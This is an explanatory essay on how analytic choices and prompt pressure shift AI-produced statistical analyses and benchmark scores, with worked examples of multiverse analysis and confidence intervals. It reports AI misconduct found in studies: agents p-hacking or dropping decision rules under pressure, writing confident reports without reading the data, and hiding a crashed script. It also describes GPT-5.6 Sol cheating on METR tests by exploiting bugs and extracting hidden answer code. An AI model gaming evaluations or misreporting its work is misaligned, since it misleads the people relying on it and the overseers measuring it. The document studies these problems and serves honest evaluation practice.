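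Next, the agents saw the five top-rated reports. The spread fell by 80% to 99% among agents using the measures the group was converging on, but Gao and Xiao attribute this largely to imitation. On market efficiency, 71% of the agents using one measure switched to the one in the top-rated reports. On volume, 87% of the agents that had counted dollars switched to shares, while 68% of those that had counted shares switched to dollars. It is hard to see how the same evidence could have justified both moves. Across all agents, the spread rose for some hypotheses and fell for others, because they were still divided between measures. In trial runs without strict isolation, agents had found one another's files and copied them. When several AI analysts agree, a reader therefore needs to know whether they worked separately.

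### What an AI auditor removes

If some analyses are bad, a reviewer might be able to discard them and find that the rest agree. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) tested this with four models and three datasets. The first was the football data. The second came from a randomised trial of whether AI assistance makes programmers slower, run by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The third was a long-running survey of American voters, which the agents used to test whether people who watch more television news hold policy views that fit their stated ideology more closely. Bertran and colleagues told the agents exactly which quantity to estimate, to prevent disagreements like the one between dollars and shares.

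They also varied the analyst's attitude by using five versions of the prompt, or "personas". In one the analyst was neutral, in another it suspected that the hypothesis was false, and in a third it was confident that the hypothesis was true. A fourth, confirmation-seeking prompt told the agent to search exhaustively for the specification that best supported the hypothesis while staying technically defensible. The fifth and strongest added, in capital letters, that the agent must achieve this and that the user didn't care how.

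A separate AI auditor then read the transcript of each run, including the code and its output, and scored the work on 13 dimensions. A run passed if the auditor found at most minor issues and the report contained the required estimate, a 95% confidence interval, a p-value and a verdict on the hypothesis. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real effect.) Of 4,946 runs, 3,303 passed, or 67%. These are the percentages that failed, for all models and for the models with the lowest and highest failure rates:

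| Prompt | All models | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen3 Coder 480B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 21 | 8 | 31 |
| Neutral | 23 | 5 | 29 |
| Enthusiastic | 22 | 3 | 31 |
| Confirmation-seeking | 53 | 41 | 82 |
| Strongly confirmation-seeking | 57 | 48 | 84 |

The auditor removed runs with invented results, wrongly built variables, the wrong target quantity or no statement of uncertainty. Bertran and colleagues had good reason to look for invented results, because in early trials a faulty set-up had prevented some agents from opening the data and they wrote confident reports anyway. The published failure rates combine all these faults, so we can't tell from them how often an agent left out a confidence interval. The auditor also removed much of the most aggressive searching, and the personas' p-values were closer together afterwards.

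Large differences remained among the runs that passed. The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis differed between the sceptical prompt and the strongest confirmation-seeking prompt by 34 percentage points on the voter survey and 66 on the programming trial, with the football data in between. Under the strongest prompt, agents removed statistical outliers much more often in the programming trial, tended to ignore the sampling weights in the voter survey, and did less to account for repeated observations of the same player in the football data. A reviewer could accept each of these choices if the report explained it, though some are easier to defend than others.

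The auditor was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also one of the four analyst models. Two of the researchers checked a sample of its verdicts and found no disagreement large enough to change the main results. A better auditor would probably reject more of the weak analyses, but some of the sound ones would still give different answers.

### Whether an opinion is enough

The gap of 34 to 66 points is a poor guide to how much ordinary reports vary, because few people who commission an evaluation tell the analyst that they don't care how it gets the right answer. The gap measures what a determined user can get past an auditor. Bertran and colleagues' milder prompts had much less effect. The two confirmation-seeking prompts drove the separation in p-values, and calling the hypothesis plausible or implausible left the failure rate almost unchanged.

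Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, argue that giving an AI agent an opinion is enough to move its results. They gave agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 a short paragraph stating a belief and asked them to analyse the data rigorously, without asking for any particular result. The four questions were about the effects of immigration on support for welfare, of coffee on health, of social media on teenagers' mental health, and of the balance between two groups of gut bacteria on body weight. Twenty agents worked on each side of each question. Each agent fitted ten models in each of ten rounds, looked at the results as it went, and chose one of the 100 models to report.

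The agents' findings followed their assigned beliefs on all four questions. The two sides differed over the direction of the effect for immigration and coffee, but only over its size for social media and gut bacteria, so "opposing conclusions" is a little strong for the last two. On immigration, the gap between the two sides' average estimates was 72% as large as the gap between pro- and anti-immigration researchers who had earlier analysed the same data. A smaller gap appeared even after Miao and colleagues shuffled the data to break any link between immigration and attitudes. The logs show two causes. The sides began with nearly identical results, which diverged over the ten rounds as the agents tried different models, and each agent then tended to report a result that suited its belief.

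Miao and colleagues' AI reviewer found no major methodological error in 137 of the 160 analyses (86%). Bertran and colleagues' figure was lower, at 67%, but their auditor read the whole transcript, while Miao and colleagues' reviewer read a structured summary of the chosen analysis, about as much as a reader of a published paper would see. Also, none of Miao and colleagues' agents had instructions to hunt for support. Miao and colleagues showed 40 of the summaries to people with doctoral-level training in statistics, three for each summary. At least two of the three passed the analysis in 31 cases, though individual reviewers often disagreed.

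Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, used the same immigration question and got a different result. They ran two agents, Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5, 20 times each. When the prompt gave the agents an anti-immigration view, both changed their methods, but their estimates and verdicts stayed about the same on average.

The results may conflict partly because the studies made different comparisons. Miao and colleagues compared two opposite beliefs, which should produce a larger gap than comparing one belief with a neutral prompt. They also required every agent to try 100 models and submit one, which left plenty of room for selection. Alizadeh and colleagues' agents reported all the models they had run, an average of 53 per run for Claude Code and 18 for Codex, and a single convenient result counts for less in such a list. The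 AI models differed as well, and *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) reports that the newest ones seem to resist steering by persona. Together these results suggest that an opinion in the prompt matters most when the agent searches widely and reports one analysis. Evaluation reports often have a single headline score, so in that respect they are closer to Miao and colleagues' set-up.

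### When the user wants a result

A user can also push for a result without giving the agent an opinion. *Do Claude Code and Codex p-Hack?* (Asher et al., 2026) tested this on four published political-science datasets where the original studies had found little or no effect. P-hacking means trying different analyses until one is statistically significant. According to the summary in *Reporting Under Pressure* (Balani and Panda, 2026), the agents refused direct requests for significant results, calling them scientific misconduct, and their estimates stayed stable. But when the prompt presented the search through alternative analyses as a way to report uncertainty, the agents searched systematically and reported inflated estimates. The inflation was larger where the research design left more choices open.

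This is awkward for anyone who wants more complete reports, because "explore the alternatives and report the upper bound" is close to a sensible instruction. The sensible version is to report the whole range.

Gunsilius and colleagues found that newer agents reported false positives at high rates even without a disguised request. They simulated data in which every true effect was zero and asked for "one compelling, defensible finding". A test chosen in advance would be significant at the 5% level in about 5% of such datasets. Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result in 54% and GPT-6.1-Sol in 88%, and the highest rate among the four agents tested was 98%. Running 15 independent tests on each dataset and reporting only the best would give a rate of 54%, and running 41 would give 88%. The prompt let the agents decide what to test, which is much more freedom than a benchmark with a fixed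 metric allows.

To measure how far an agent's choice depends on the results, Gunsilius and colleagues run it again on smaller random samples of the data. They run the agent's original code on each sample first, and sort the samples by whether the original analysis looks at least as significant there as it did in the report. They then let a fresh agent start from the original prompt and check whether it picks the same analysis. The selection multiplier is the probability that the agent picks the analysis when it looks that good, divided by the probability that it picks it at all:

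λ = Pr(agent picks the analysis | p ≤ reported p) / Pr(agent picks the analysis)

Multiplying a reported p-value by a factor, λ, corrects for an AI system choosing its analysis based on the results. If the choice doesn't depend on the results, λ is 1. On the immigration data, λ was 2.42 for GPT-6-Luna, even though it had explicitly tried to limit its own search. A reported p-value of 0.03 would then become about 0.07, which is not significant at the 5% level. On another dataset, Claude Sonnet 5.5 kept choosing the same analysis whatever the results were. The method requires many extra runs and an agent that returns to the same analysis reasonably often. It also can't correct for a person who rewrites the prompt after seeing an answer.

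The agents sometimes adjusted their p-values for the number of tests they had tried. Gunsilius and colleagues show that the adjustment didn't solve the problem, because the agents had chosen which tests to count after looking at the data.

### Same numbers, different verdict

Pressure can also change an agent's conclusion without much change in its estimates. When Alizadeh and colleagues told their agents to look for results that supported the hypothesis, Claude Code's estimates hardly changed, but the share of its reports that declared the hypothesis supported rose from 10% to 90%. An agent can base its verdict on a rule, such as requiring at least four of six estimates to be negative and significant. Under pressure, Claude Code mostly left out its decision rule rather than adopting a looser one. A reader who checked every number in such a report would find no errors, but could notice that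 the report never stated which results would have failed to support the hypothesis.

This happens with human analysts too. In Breznau and colleagues' study, the share of each team's tests that supported the hypothesis explained only about a third of the variation in the teams' conclusions.

A companion experiment in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) included tasks that lacked the data or code needed to reproduce a published result. The right response was to flag this. With an ordinary prompt, Claude Code did so in 100% of these cases and Codex in 90%. With a prompt that nudged them towards confirming the original result, the rates fell to 70% and 60%. Overall accuracy held steady or improved under the same nudge, so an average score would not have shown the drop.

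Balani and Panda separated changes in fact from changes in tone. They gave a language model a summary of statistics from an experiment on language models, which makes theirs the closest of these studies to benchmark reporting. There were four versions of the summary. One contained a real effect, and one an apparent effect that the length of the responses explained. The other two showed no significant effect, one with 120 observations and the other with only 24. The request was neutral, asked for honesty, demanded brutal criticism, or asked for the strongest positive case. The model answered each combination 30 times, and an AI judge compared the answers with the correct interpretation. The table shows how many of the 30 got the facts wrong:

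| Data in the summary | Neutral | Honest | Brutally critical | Strongest positive case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real effect | 0 | 0 | 29 | 1 |
| Apparent effect, explained by length | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No effect, 120 observations | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| No significant effect, 24 observations | 1 | 4 | 21 | 30 |

Balani and Panda say the two worst cells account for nearly all the factual errors. By these counts, those cells account for 59 of 88, and the brutally critical reading of the small study adds another 21. In the critical condition, the model dismissed a real effect by raising doubts about the sample size or the judge. Asking for harsh criticism, which people often do to guard against hype, produced more wrong conclusions about a real effect here than asking for a positive case did.

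Surprisingly, most of the 30 wrong answers in the bottom right cell described the result as a clean or credible null rather than claiming a positive effect. A study with 24 observations can't support that conclusion, and Kirgis and colleagues found the same mistake in agents' research papers. The average number of hedging words per answer also fell, from 6.8 under the neutral request to 1.6.

Tone changed much more widely. Brutal criticism made the wording more negative or defensive in at least 83% of answers for every kind of data, even where the facts stayed correct. The request for a positive case changed the tone in 90% of answers about the larger study with no effect, but in only 13% of answers about the effect that length explained. The judge could mark one answer for both faults, so the two counts overlap.

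Each row of the table uses one fixed summary, repeated 30 times under each request. The results are convincing for those four summaries, but they can't show how the model would treat another real effect or small study. An AI judge decided what counted as wrong, and a stricter or looser reading of "credible null" would change the most striking cell.

### Benchmark results

None of these experiments gave AI systems a benchmark's item-level results and asked each system for an evaluation report. The most direct evidence on reporting choices in AI evaluation is still Luo and colleagues' finding that research agents often failed to report both requested metrics.

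Results may vary less in benchmark analysis. Many benchmarks come with a fixed metric and grading program, and the systems under comparison usually answer the same questions, so the analyst doesn't have to decide which background differences to control for. Asher and colleagues found less inflation where the design left fewer choices, which is consistent with this. But Bertran and colleagues' programming trial was a randomised experiment with a fixed target quantity, and choices about outliers still affected its results. It had the largest gap between personas of the three datasets.

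Benchmark analysts face similar choices. They must decide how to count refusals, unreadable answers and timeouts, and how to treat repeated answers to the same question. If a model answers 100 questions ten times each, counting these as 1,000 independent results can make the standard error about three times too small.

The choice of average can reverse a ranking, much as the choice between dollars and shares did for trading volume. Suppose a benchmark has 800 coding questions and 200 law questions. Model C gets 90% of the coding questions and 60% of the law questions right, and Model D gets 85% and 75%. C leads by 84% to 83% if every question counts equally, but D leads by 80% to 75% if the two subjects count equally. An agent could report only one of these averages without making an arithmetic mistake.

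We don't know how often AI analysts would disagree about such a ranking, or whether each model tends to average in a particular way, as the Claude and Codex agents tended to use particular measures of trading volume. An AI analyst may also share a developer with the system it is evaluating, a conflict of interest that has no counterpart in the football or immigration data. Studying these questions would be cheap, because each of Miao and colleagues' analyses took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68. At that price, 50 independent reports on one set of benchmark results would cost about $84.

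## Fixing the analysis in advance and showing the alternatives

Analysts should deal with analytic flexibility in two ways. They should choose the main analysis before seeing any results, so that the results can't influence the choice, and they should report what the other defensible analyses would have given. Choosing in advance isn't enough, because the conclusion may still depend on a choice made in good faith, and readers need to know if it does.

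### The choices in a benchmark analysis

Even a simple benchmark involves about eight decisions:

| Choice | Some defensible options |
|---|---|
| Which items count | All items; only those that run properly |
| Timeouts, refusals and unreadable answers | Failures; dropped; a separate category |
| Rule-breaking by the system | Failures; dropped |
| Attempts per item | One; the average of several; a pass if any attempt succeeds |
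| Prompt and scaffold | The benchmark's default; the developer's recommended set-up |
| Averaging | Every item counts equally; every subject counts equally |
| Baseline | The previous version; a competitor; a system that always gives the same answer |
| Stopping rule | A fixed number of runs; a fixed budget |

The scaffold is the software around a model that supplies its tools and manages its steps. The number of attempts can change the score substantially. A model with a 50% chance of passing each item on any attempt scores 50% with one attempt, but about 97% with five if any success counts.

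Developers differ even on which items to include. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 software-repair tasks, some of which don't run reliably on every company's machines. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, Epoch uses 484 of the tasks, OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5, and Anthropic used 489 for Claude Sonnet 3.7 but all 500 for later models. OpenAI reported a score of 54.6% for GPT-4.1 when it announced the model, and added that the score would fall to 52.1% if the 23 tasks it left out counted as failures. The gap grows with the score, so a model with 90% on the same 477 tasks would fall to 85.9%.

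Many studies don't mention refusals. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) adapted seven academic studies of persuasion by language models and found that five didn't state how they handled refusals. Its main analysis scores refusals as zero, and a second analysis leaves them out. Someone choosing a product probably wants the first figure, because users will encounter refusals too, while someone worried about what happens if the safeguards fail wants the second.

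Software can also misclassify an outcome. In *JudgeSense* (2026), a study of how prompt wording affects judge models, one judge refused to rate a quarter of the items in one task and another refused none. A program that treats refusals as unreadable answers would report a formatting problem that doesn't exist. The run record should therefore list timeouts, refusals and unreadable answers separately, even if the main analysis scores them all as failures.

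### Choosing the main analysis before the results

The safest plan is a finished script that turns raw results into the headline score. A written plan leaves more room for interpretation, and in the eye study Claude wrote code that departed from some of its own best plans. The analyst can test the script on made-up results, then save it in a version-control system that records the date.

*RefusalBench* (2026), which measures how often models refuse prompts about biological research, froze its prompts under a version-control tag before running any model. It also reports that timeouts caused the loss of six of 13,395 trials, spread over three models and two prompts. Reporting the number lets readers see that the loss is too small to matter here.

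Gaps in an analysis plan are hard to spot by reading it. Bertran and colleagues suggest giving the documented method to many AI analysts and measuring how much their results still vary. They tried this with the method of one human team from the football study, and the agents' estimates clustered around the team's own. Before the real run, an evaluator could give several agents a draft plan and made-up results. If the agents calculate different scores, the plan is missing a rule.

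If a kind of failure turns up that the plan doesn't cover, the analyst should decide how to score it before working out which model that decision would help, and the report should describe the decision as a departure from the plan.

The analyst also needs a log of every run, including crashed and abandoned ones. Otherwise nobody can tell whether the reported run was the only one or the best of five. The software that launches the runs should create each entry when the run starts, before the result is known. I wouldn't leave this to the agent, since in the eye study Claude replaced a crashed script without disclosing it. A useful entry gives the model version, the settings, the reason the run ended and whether anyone had seen partial scores by then. The report can then state, for example, that the team started nine runs, completed eight and stopped one because of a server failure.

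### Two figures in one sentence

Suppose an agent attempts 200 tasks, passes 120, fails 50 and runs out of time on 30. Its score is 60.0% if timeouts count as failures (120 of 200) and 70.6% if the analyst drops them (120 of 170). A report can give both scores in one sentence: "The agent passed 60.0% of the 200 tasks, counting 30 timeouts as failures, and 70.6% of the 170 tasks it finished in time."

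The higher figure estimates the score on all 200 tasks only if the agent would have passed the unfinished tasks at the same rate as the others. That is usually doubtful, because hard tasks tend to take longer. The analyst can avoid the assumption by reporting the two extremes, which are 60.0% if the agent would have failed all 30 unfinished tasks and 75.0% if it would have passed them all. *JudgeSense* gives worst-case bounds like these for judges that refuse to answer.

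The rule can also change which of two agents scores higher. Suppose a second, faster agent passes 126 tasks, fails 70 and times out on 4. It leads 63.0% to 60.0% if timeouts count as failures, but trails 64.3% to 70.6% if the analyst drops them. A report comparing the two should give both results, because the choice of agent depends on whether the user can allow more time.

### METR's three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol

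METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task the model completes half of the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. METR estimates this by fitting a curve to the model's successes and failures on tasks of different lengths and finding where the curve crosses 50%.

In June 2026, METR (2026) ran this test on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the model often cheated. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The result depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts:

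| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | – |

The figures are far apart partly because few of the tasks are long. When METR (2026) introduced the current set in January, only 31 of its 228 tasks took a person eight hours or more. If a model passes most of those, the 50% point lies beyond the task lengths that METR can test, and a few changed verdicts can move it a long way. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which explains the very wide interval.

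Any one of these figures alone would have misled readers. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that 11.3 hours is about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks. The model would have seemed unremarkable to readers who saw only the 11.3-hour figure and a huge advance to those who saw only the 270-hour one. Neither group would have learned that METR detected more cheating in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. Including the confidence interval for the 11.3-hour estimate wouldn't have alerted readers to the problem, because it runs from 5 to 40 hours and contains neither of the other two estimates.

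The 11.3-hour figure came from a standard rule METR already had, so METR hadn't picked it to suit anyone. It still declined to treat any of the three numbers as a robust measurement. It concluded that the model was not far beyond its competitors, relying instead on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend.

Curve-fitting choices also matter, though much less in this case. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting a mistake in its statistical model had lowered its time-horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* links to the raw data and analysis code, so outsiders can try other choices.

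### Multiverse analysis step by step

Eight choices with two options each give 256 possible analyses. Multiverse analysis, a term Steegen and colleagues introduced in 2016, means running all or many of the defensible ones and reporting the spread of results.

The analyst first lists the choices and the defensible options for each. Simonsohn and colleagues, who developed a closely related method called specification-curve analysis, require each analysis to have a theoretical reason, be statistically valid, and not duplicate another. A script then runs every combination. The analyst sorts the results from lowest to highest, shows which options produced each one, and works out which choice made the most difference.

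The 200-task example is small enough to do in full. Suppose 140 of the tasks are about coding and 60 are about research. The agent passes 96 coding tasks, fails 30 and times out on 14. On research it passes 24, fails 20 and times out on 16. Ten of the failures, eight in coding and two in research, are on tasks that turn out to have faulty tests. Three choices with two options each give eight scores:

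| Score | Timeouts | Faulty tasks | Averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54.3% | Failures | Kept | By subject |
| 57.1% | Failures | Dropped | By subject |
| 60.0% | Failures | Kept | By task |
| 63.2% | Failures | Dropped | By task |
| 65.4% | Dropped | Kept | By subject |
| 69.2% | Dropped | Dropped | By subject |
| 70.6% | Dropped | Kept | By task |
| 75.0% | Dropped | Dropped | By task |

The analyst finds the effect of each choice by comparing the average of the four scores under one option with the average of the four under the other. Dropping timeouts raises the score by 11.4 points, averaging by task rather than by subject raises it by 5.7, and dropping the faulty tasks raises it by 3.6. The analyst could report this in two sentences: "The score was 60.0% under the analysis we fixed in advance and between 54.3% and 75.0% under the eight analyses we considered defensible. The treatment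 of timeouts made the largest difference."

This range isn't a confidence interval, and each of the eight scores has its own sampling error as well.

Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, ran a multiverse of the same size on Arena-Hard, a real benchmark in which a judge model decides which of two models gave the better answer to each of 500 prompts. Yorke kept the answers fixed and varied the judge's instructions in three ways: whether it put accuracy first, whether it reasoned before giving a verdict, and whether the prompt described the task as coding assistance. On a scale where 50 means the two models are level, the four set-ups with reasoning scored from 52.96 to 53.87, and the four without it scored from 49.36 to 49.92. Removing the reasoning lowered the score by 3.72 points on average, while each of the other two choices moved it by less than half a point. The version without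 reasoning also left out some other instructions, so the reasoning may not account for the whole drop.

Yorke also repeated every set-up unchanged. Three identical runs of the default gave 52.82, 54.02 and 53.50, so a difference of half a point between two set-ups could easily be noise. An analyst who runs each combination only once can't see this variation. Yorke recommends choosing a small set of alternatives in advance and repeating each of them. This seems to me more realistic for a routine evaluation than running hundreds of combinations.

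### Agentic multiverse analysis

When an analysis involves many choices, listing and running the alternatives by hand takes a lot of work. Gao and Xiao designed a system of AI agents to do this, called agentic multiverse analysis, and tried it on ten published studies in information systems, finance and economics. In their trading experiment, independent agents had mostly rediscovered the same few choices, so the system uses one agent to list the options and others to do the checking.

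The first agent reproduces the published result, and the others start only after it succeeds. A second agent reads the data and code and lists the options, between 138 and 266 for each paper. A third rates every option as valid, questionable or invalid, selects the combinations to run, and chooses the method for calculating statistical significance, all before any estimate exists. A fourth writes the script that runs these combinations, and a fifth reviews the code and can block the results until the fourth has fixed any serious fault. The last two compare the findings with the published text and write the report, in which every number must come directly from the scripts.

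The code reviews found five faults serious enough to make the results untrustworthy and about 40 other major ones. One agent had described an invalid procedure as a randomisation test, and the procedure would have produced plausible numbers. The ten assessments cost $553 in total, and the median paper took 3.2 hours of agent time.

Gao and Xiao summarise each paper by its survival rate, the share of valid analyses in which the effect has the published direction and is statistically significant. The rates ranged from 0% to 78%. They find the decisive choice by comparing survival rates between the options for each choice. One paper's conclusion survived in 58% of the analyses that used the published definition of the outcome and in 2% of those that used an alternative. The papers gave most of the decisive choices little or no discussion. Five of the ten papers also made an explicit claim about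 a particular choice that their own data contradicted, often that the choice didn't affect the results.

The survival rate is not a statistical test. A low rate may mean only that the study was too small to detect the effect reliably, and a high rate can also be misleading. In one paper, 91 of 192 analyses supported the conclusion, but 90 of those 91 also found an "effect" before the treatment.

The method should transfer easily to AI benchmarks, though nobody has yet shown how well it works on them. The conclusion to test could be that Model C beats Model D, and the survival rate would be the share of valid analyses in which C has a significant lead. Benchmark scripts are usually simpler than the economic models in these papers, so the checking should be easier.

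### Choices that nobody listed

A multiverse can only include choices that someone has thought of. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) examined 207 of the AI analyses of the football data from Bertran and colleagues' experiment. Bertran and colleagues had sorted the agents' decisions into 21 fixed categories, and a third of the 1,120 items fitted none of them. Many of these may not have affected the results, but *ForkSCOPE* gives an example from the original experiment in which an unlisted decision changed the conclusion.

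ForkSCOPE builds the list of choices from the code instead. Language models extract each decision from the scripts and merge those that do the same thing under different names. They then classify two decisions as rival options for a single choice if one competent analyst could not do both in the same script. The system found 317 choices in 223 analyses, 19 of which were by human teams. Only 17 of the choices were both common and contested. The total isn't reliable, since repeated runs on identical input gave between about 281 and 317. But the common choices were stable. All 40 that appeared in more than ten analyses in one full run also appeared in a second.

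From the reports' prose alone, the system recovered only about 64% of the decisions in the AI analysts' code and about 53% of those in the human analysts' code. An evaluator who wants a full list of choices should therefore have a person or a second model read the scoring script rather than rely on the analyst's description.

### Who decides which options are defensible

An analyst who reports several analyses can still choose the set that gives the result they want. In the 200-task example, someone who wanted a low score could say that timeouts are obviously failures and report a range of 54.3% to 63.2%, while someone who wanted a high score could say that they are obviously technical faults and report 65.4% to 75.0%. The two ranges don't overlap, though either one alone would look like a thorough check.

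Fixing the list of analysis options in advance helps, as does publishing the rejected options with the reasons. Having another person or model propose options also helps, because a single model will miss some. When Gao and Xiao repeated their ten assessments with a model from another company, the two models agreed on the overall verdict for six of the ten papers. For one of the other four, the second model did not propose an adjustment for existing trends, and it put the survival rate at 46% instead of 10%.

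Miao and colleagues propose a way to detect a convenient choice of analysis after the fact. In their method, Agentic Bootstrap, agents carry out many plausible analyses of the same data and log each one. The "m-value" is the probability that a plausible analysis would give a claim at least as extreme as the reported one. If only 4 of 200 analyses gave a score at least as high as the one in the report, the m-value would be about 0.02, and the reader would have reason to ask why the analyst chose that analysis. A low m-value doesn't prove the analyst was wrong, since the agents may all have missed the best method.

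The opposite objection is that a multiverse can include too much. Del Giudice and Gangestad argue that most multiverse analyses don't justify their alternatives, and that poor ones can hide a sound result in a meaningless spread of estimates. METR's figures show why this is a serious problem. A time horizon calculated with cheating counted as success measures a different ability from one calculated with cheating counted as failure, so the gap between 11.3 and 270 hours isn't simply uncertainty about one quantity. METR was still right to publish both figures, because the gap shows how much the result depended on detecting the cheating. But averaging them, or describing the model's time horizon as "between 11 and 270 hours", would make no sense.

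An independent check on each option reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Gao and Xiao's agents rejected 281 of 1,857 options as invalid and flagged another 624 as questionable, but the second company's model gave the same rating to only 66% of the options that both considered. Since people will disagree too, the report should explain why it includes each option that changes the conclusion, so that readers who reject the option can ignore its results. The number of analyses on each side shouldn't decide the conclusion, because anyone can add ten near-copies of an analysis they favour.

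## Calculating and stating the uncertainty

The score depends partly on chance, even when the analyst has fixed the analysis in advance. Calculating a confidence interval often takes only one line of code, but few researchers do it. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) cites a survey of more than 400 benchmark papers in which only 16% reported any statistics.

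### What would change in a repeat

A score can vary by chance with the choice of items, the model's answers, and the grader, which may score the same answer differently each time. An interval accounts only for the sources of variation that the analyst includes in the calculation. The usual formulas also assume that every grade is correct, so the interval doesn't show whether the grader is consistently too generous.

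Which sources of uncertainty to include depends on what the reader wants to know. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) distinguishes performance on a fixed benchmark from performance on the wider population of tasks. Suppose a bank tests an assistant on 300 forms. If the assistant will never handle any others, only the variation between runs matters, and the bank can make that uncertainty as small as it likes by repeating the test. If the 300 forms are a sample from many thousands, repeating the test on them won't show how the assistant does on the rest.

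Most readers of a benchmark score want to know how the model would perform on a wider population of questions than the benchmark contains. An interval for that population assumes that the benchmark items are a random sample from it. Developers often pick items deliberately, so the interval often understates the true uncertainty. Milletarì and Kundu warn that more runs can't correct an unrepresentative set of tasks.

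### A single score

For pass-or-fail results on n independent items, where p is the share that passed, the standard error is:

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

For ratings or partial credit, the standard error is the standard deviation of the item scores divided by √n. Miller found that Meta's Llama 3 technical report used the pass-or-fail formula for partial credit as well, which tends to make the partial-credit intervals too wide.

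The simplest 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. It relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent scores varies from sample to sample in roughly a bell curve. About 95% of a bell curve lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre.

The simple interval has a weakness, which is that it calculates the standard error from the observed score, although the true score may be different. The Wilson interval avoids this by considering each possible true score in turn and keeping those that lie within 1.96 standard errors of the observed one, with the standard error calculated from the possible true score. Filter A blocked 40% of the 50 harmful requests. If its true recall were 27.6%, the standard error would be 6.3 points and the observed 40% would lie exactly 1.96 standard errors above it, so 27.6% is the lower end of the interval.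 The same reasoning gives an upper end of 53.8%. With z = 1.96, the formula for both ends is:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here are both intervals for the two filters:

| Measure | Score | Simple interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, A and B (1,000 requests) | 96.0% | 94.8% to 97.2% | 94.6% to 97.0% |
| Recall, A (50 harmful requests) | 40% | 26% to 54% | 28% to 54% |
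| Recall, B (50 harmful requests) | 90% | 82% to 98% | 79% to 96% |

The two formulas give nearly the same interval for accuracy, but their intervals for recall differ by up to three points. An analyst who calculated the recall interval for Filter A with n = 1,000, instead of n = 50 for the harmful requests, would get about 37% to 43%, which is far too narrow.

### Questions that come in groups

These formulas assume that the items are independent. In a reading test with several questions on each passage, they aren't, because a model that misunderstands a passage will probably get several of its questions wrong.

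Suppose a test has 200 questions on 40 passages, five on each, and a model gets 70% right. The standard formula gives a margin of 6.4 points either side. Now suppose the correlation between two scores on the same passage is 0.4. This correlation would be 0 if scores within a passage were no more alike than scores from different passages, and 1 if the model always got a passage's questions all right or all wrong. For groups of equal size m and a correlation of ρ, the variance grows by a factor called the design effect:

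Design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ = 1 + 4 × 0.4 = 2.6

The standard error grows by a factor of about 1.6, the square root of 2.6, and the margin rises to 10.2 points. The 200 questions give about as much information as 77 independent ones.

When the groups have different sizes, the analyst can use a formula that Miller takes from the social sciences:

Clustered SE = √(SE² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄))

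Here s̄ is the average score, and the sum covers every pair of different questions i and j in the same group, counted in both orders. The product is positive when both scores are above average or both are below it, so groups that pass or fail together increase the standard error. Miller applied the formula to Anthropic models on three benchmarks, with these results in percentage points:

| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Ordinary SE | Clustered SE |
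|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| MGSM (mathematics, several languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 |

Correcting for grouped questions widens the 95% margin on DROP from about 0.9 to 2.6 points, so a two-point lead that looked secure might be noise. The correction is small on RACE-H, which has only three or four questions per passage. In MGSM, each group is one problem in ten languages. The design-effect formula implies a correlation of about 0.28 between scores on two translations of the same problem, so a model often solves a problem in one language and fails it in another.

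An analyst or AI system can make this correction only if the run record lists each item's group. Reports should give the number of groups as well as the number of questions.

### Two models on the same questions

Suppose two models answer the same 200 questions:

| | Second model right | Second model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First model right | 120 | 24 |
| First model wrong | 12 | 44 |

The first model scores 72% and the second 66%, a difference of 6 points. If the models had answered two separate sets of questions, the standard error of the difference would be √(SE₁² + SE₂²), or 4.6 points. The 95% margin would be 9.0 points, so the interval would run from −3.0 to 15.0 points.

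That calculation ignores the fact that both models tend to find the same questions hard. A paired analysis scores each question as +1 if only the first model got it right, −1 if only the second did, and 0 if they did equally well. The difference between the models, d, is the average of these scores. With b = 24 and c = 12 as the counts of disagreements, its standard error is:

Paired SE = √(((b + c)/n − d²) / n)

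This gives a paired standard error of 3.0 points and a margin of 5.8, so the interval runs from 0.2 to 11.8 and excludes zero. Pairing removes more than a third of the margin without requiring extra data. If a report gives only the two separate standard errors, a reader can work out the paired one if they also know the correlation between the models' scores, which is 0.59 here. Miller therefore recommends reporting that correlation along with the paired difference and its interval.

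The exact McNemar test leads to a different conclusion on the same data. It leaves out the 164 questions on which the models did equally well and uses only the other 36, which split 24 to 12. If each of those 36 were equally likely to favour either model, a split at least this uneven in either direction would have a probability of 0.065, so the difference isn't significant at the 5% level.

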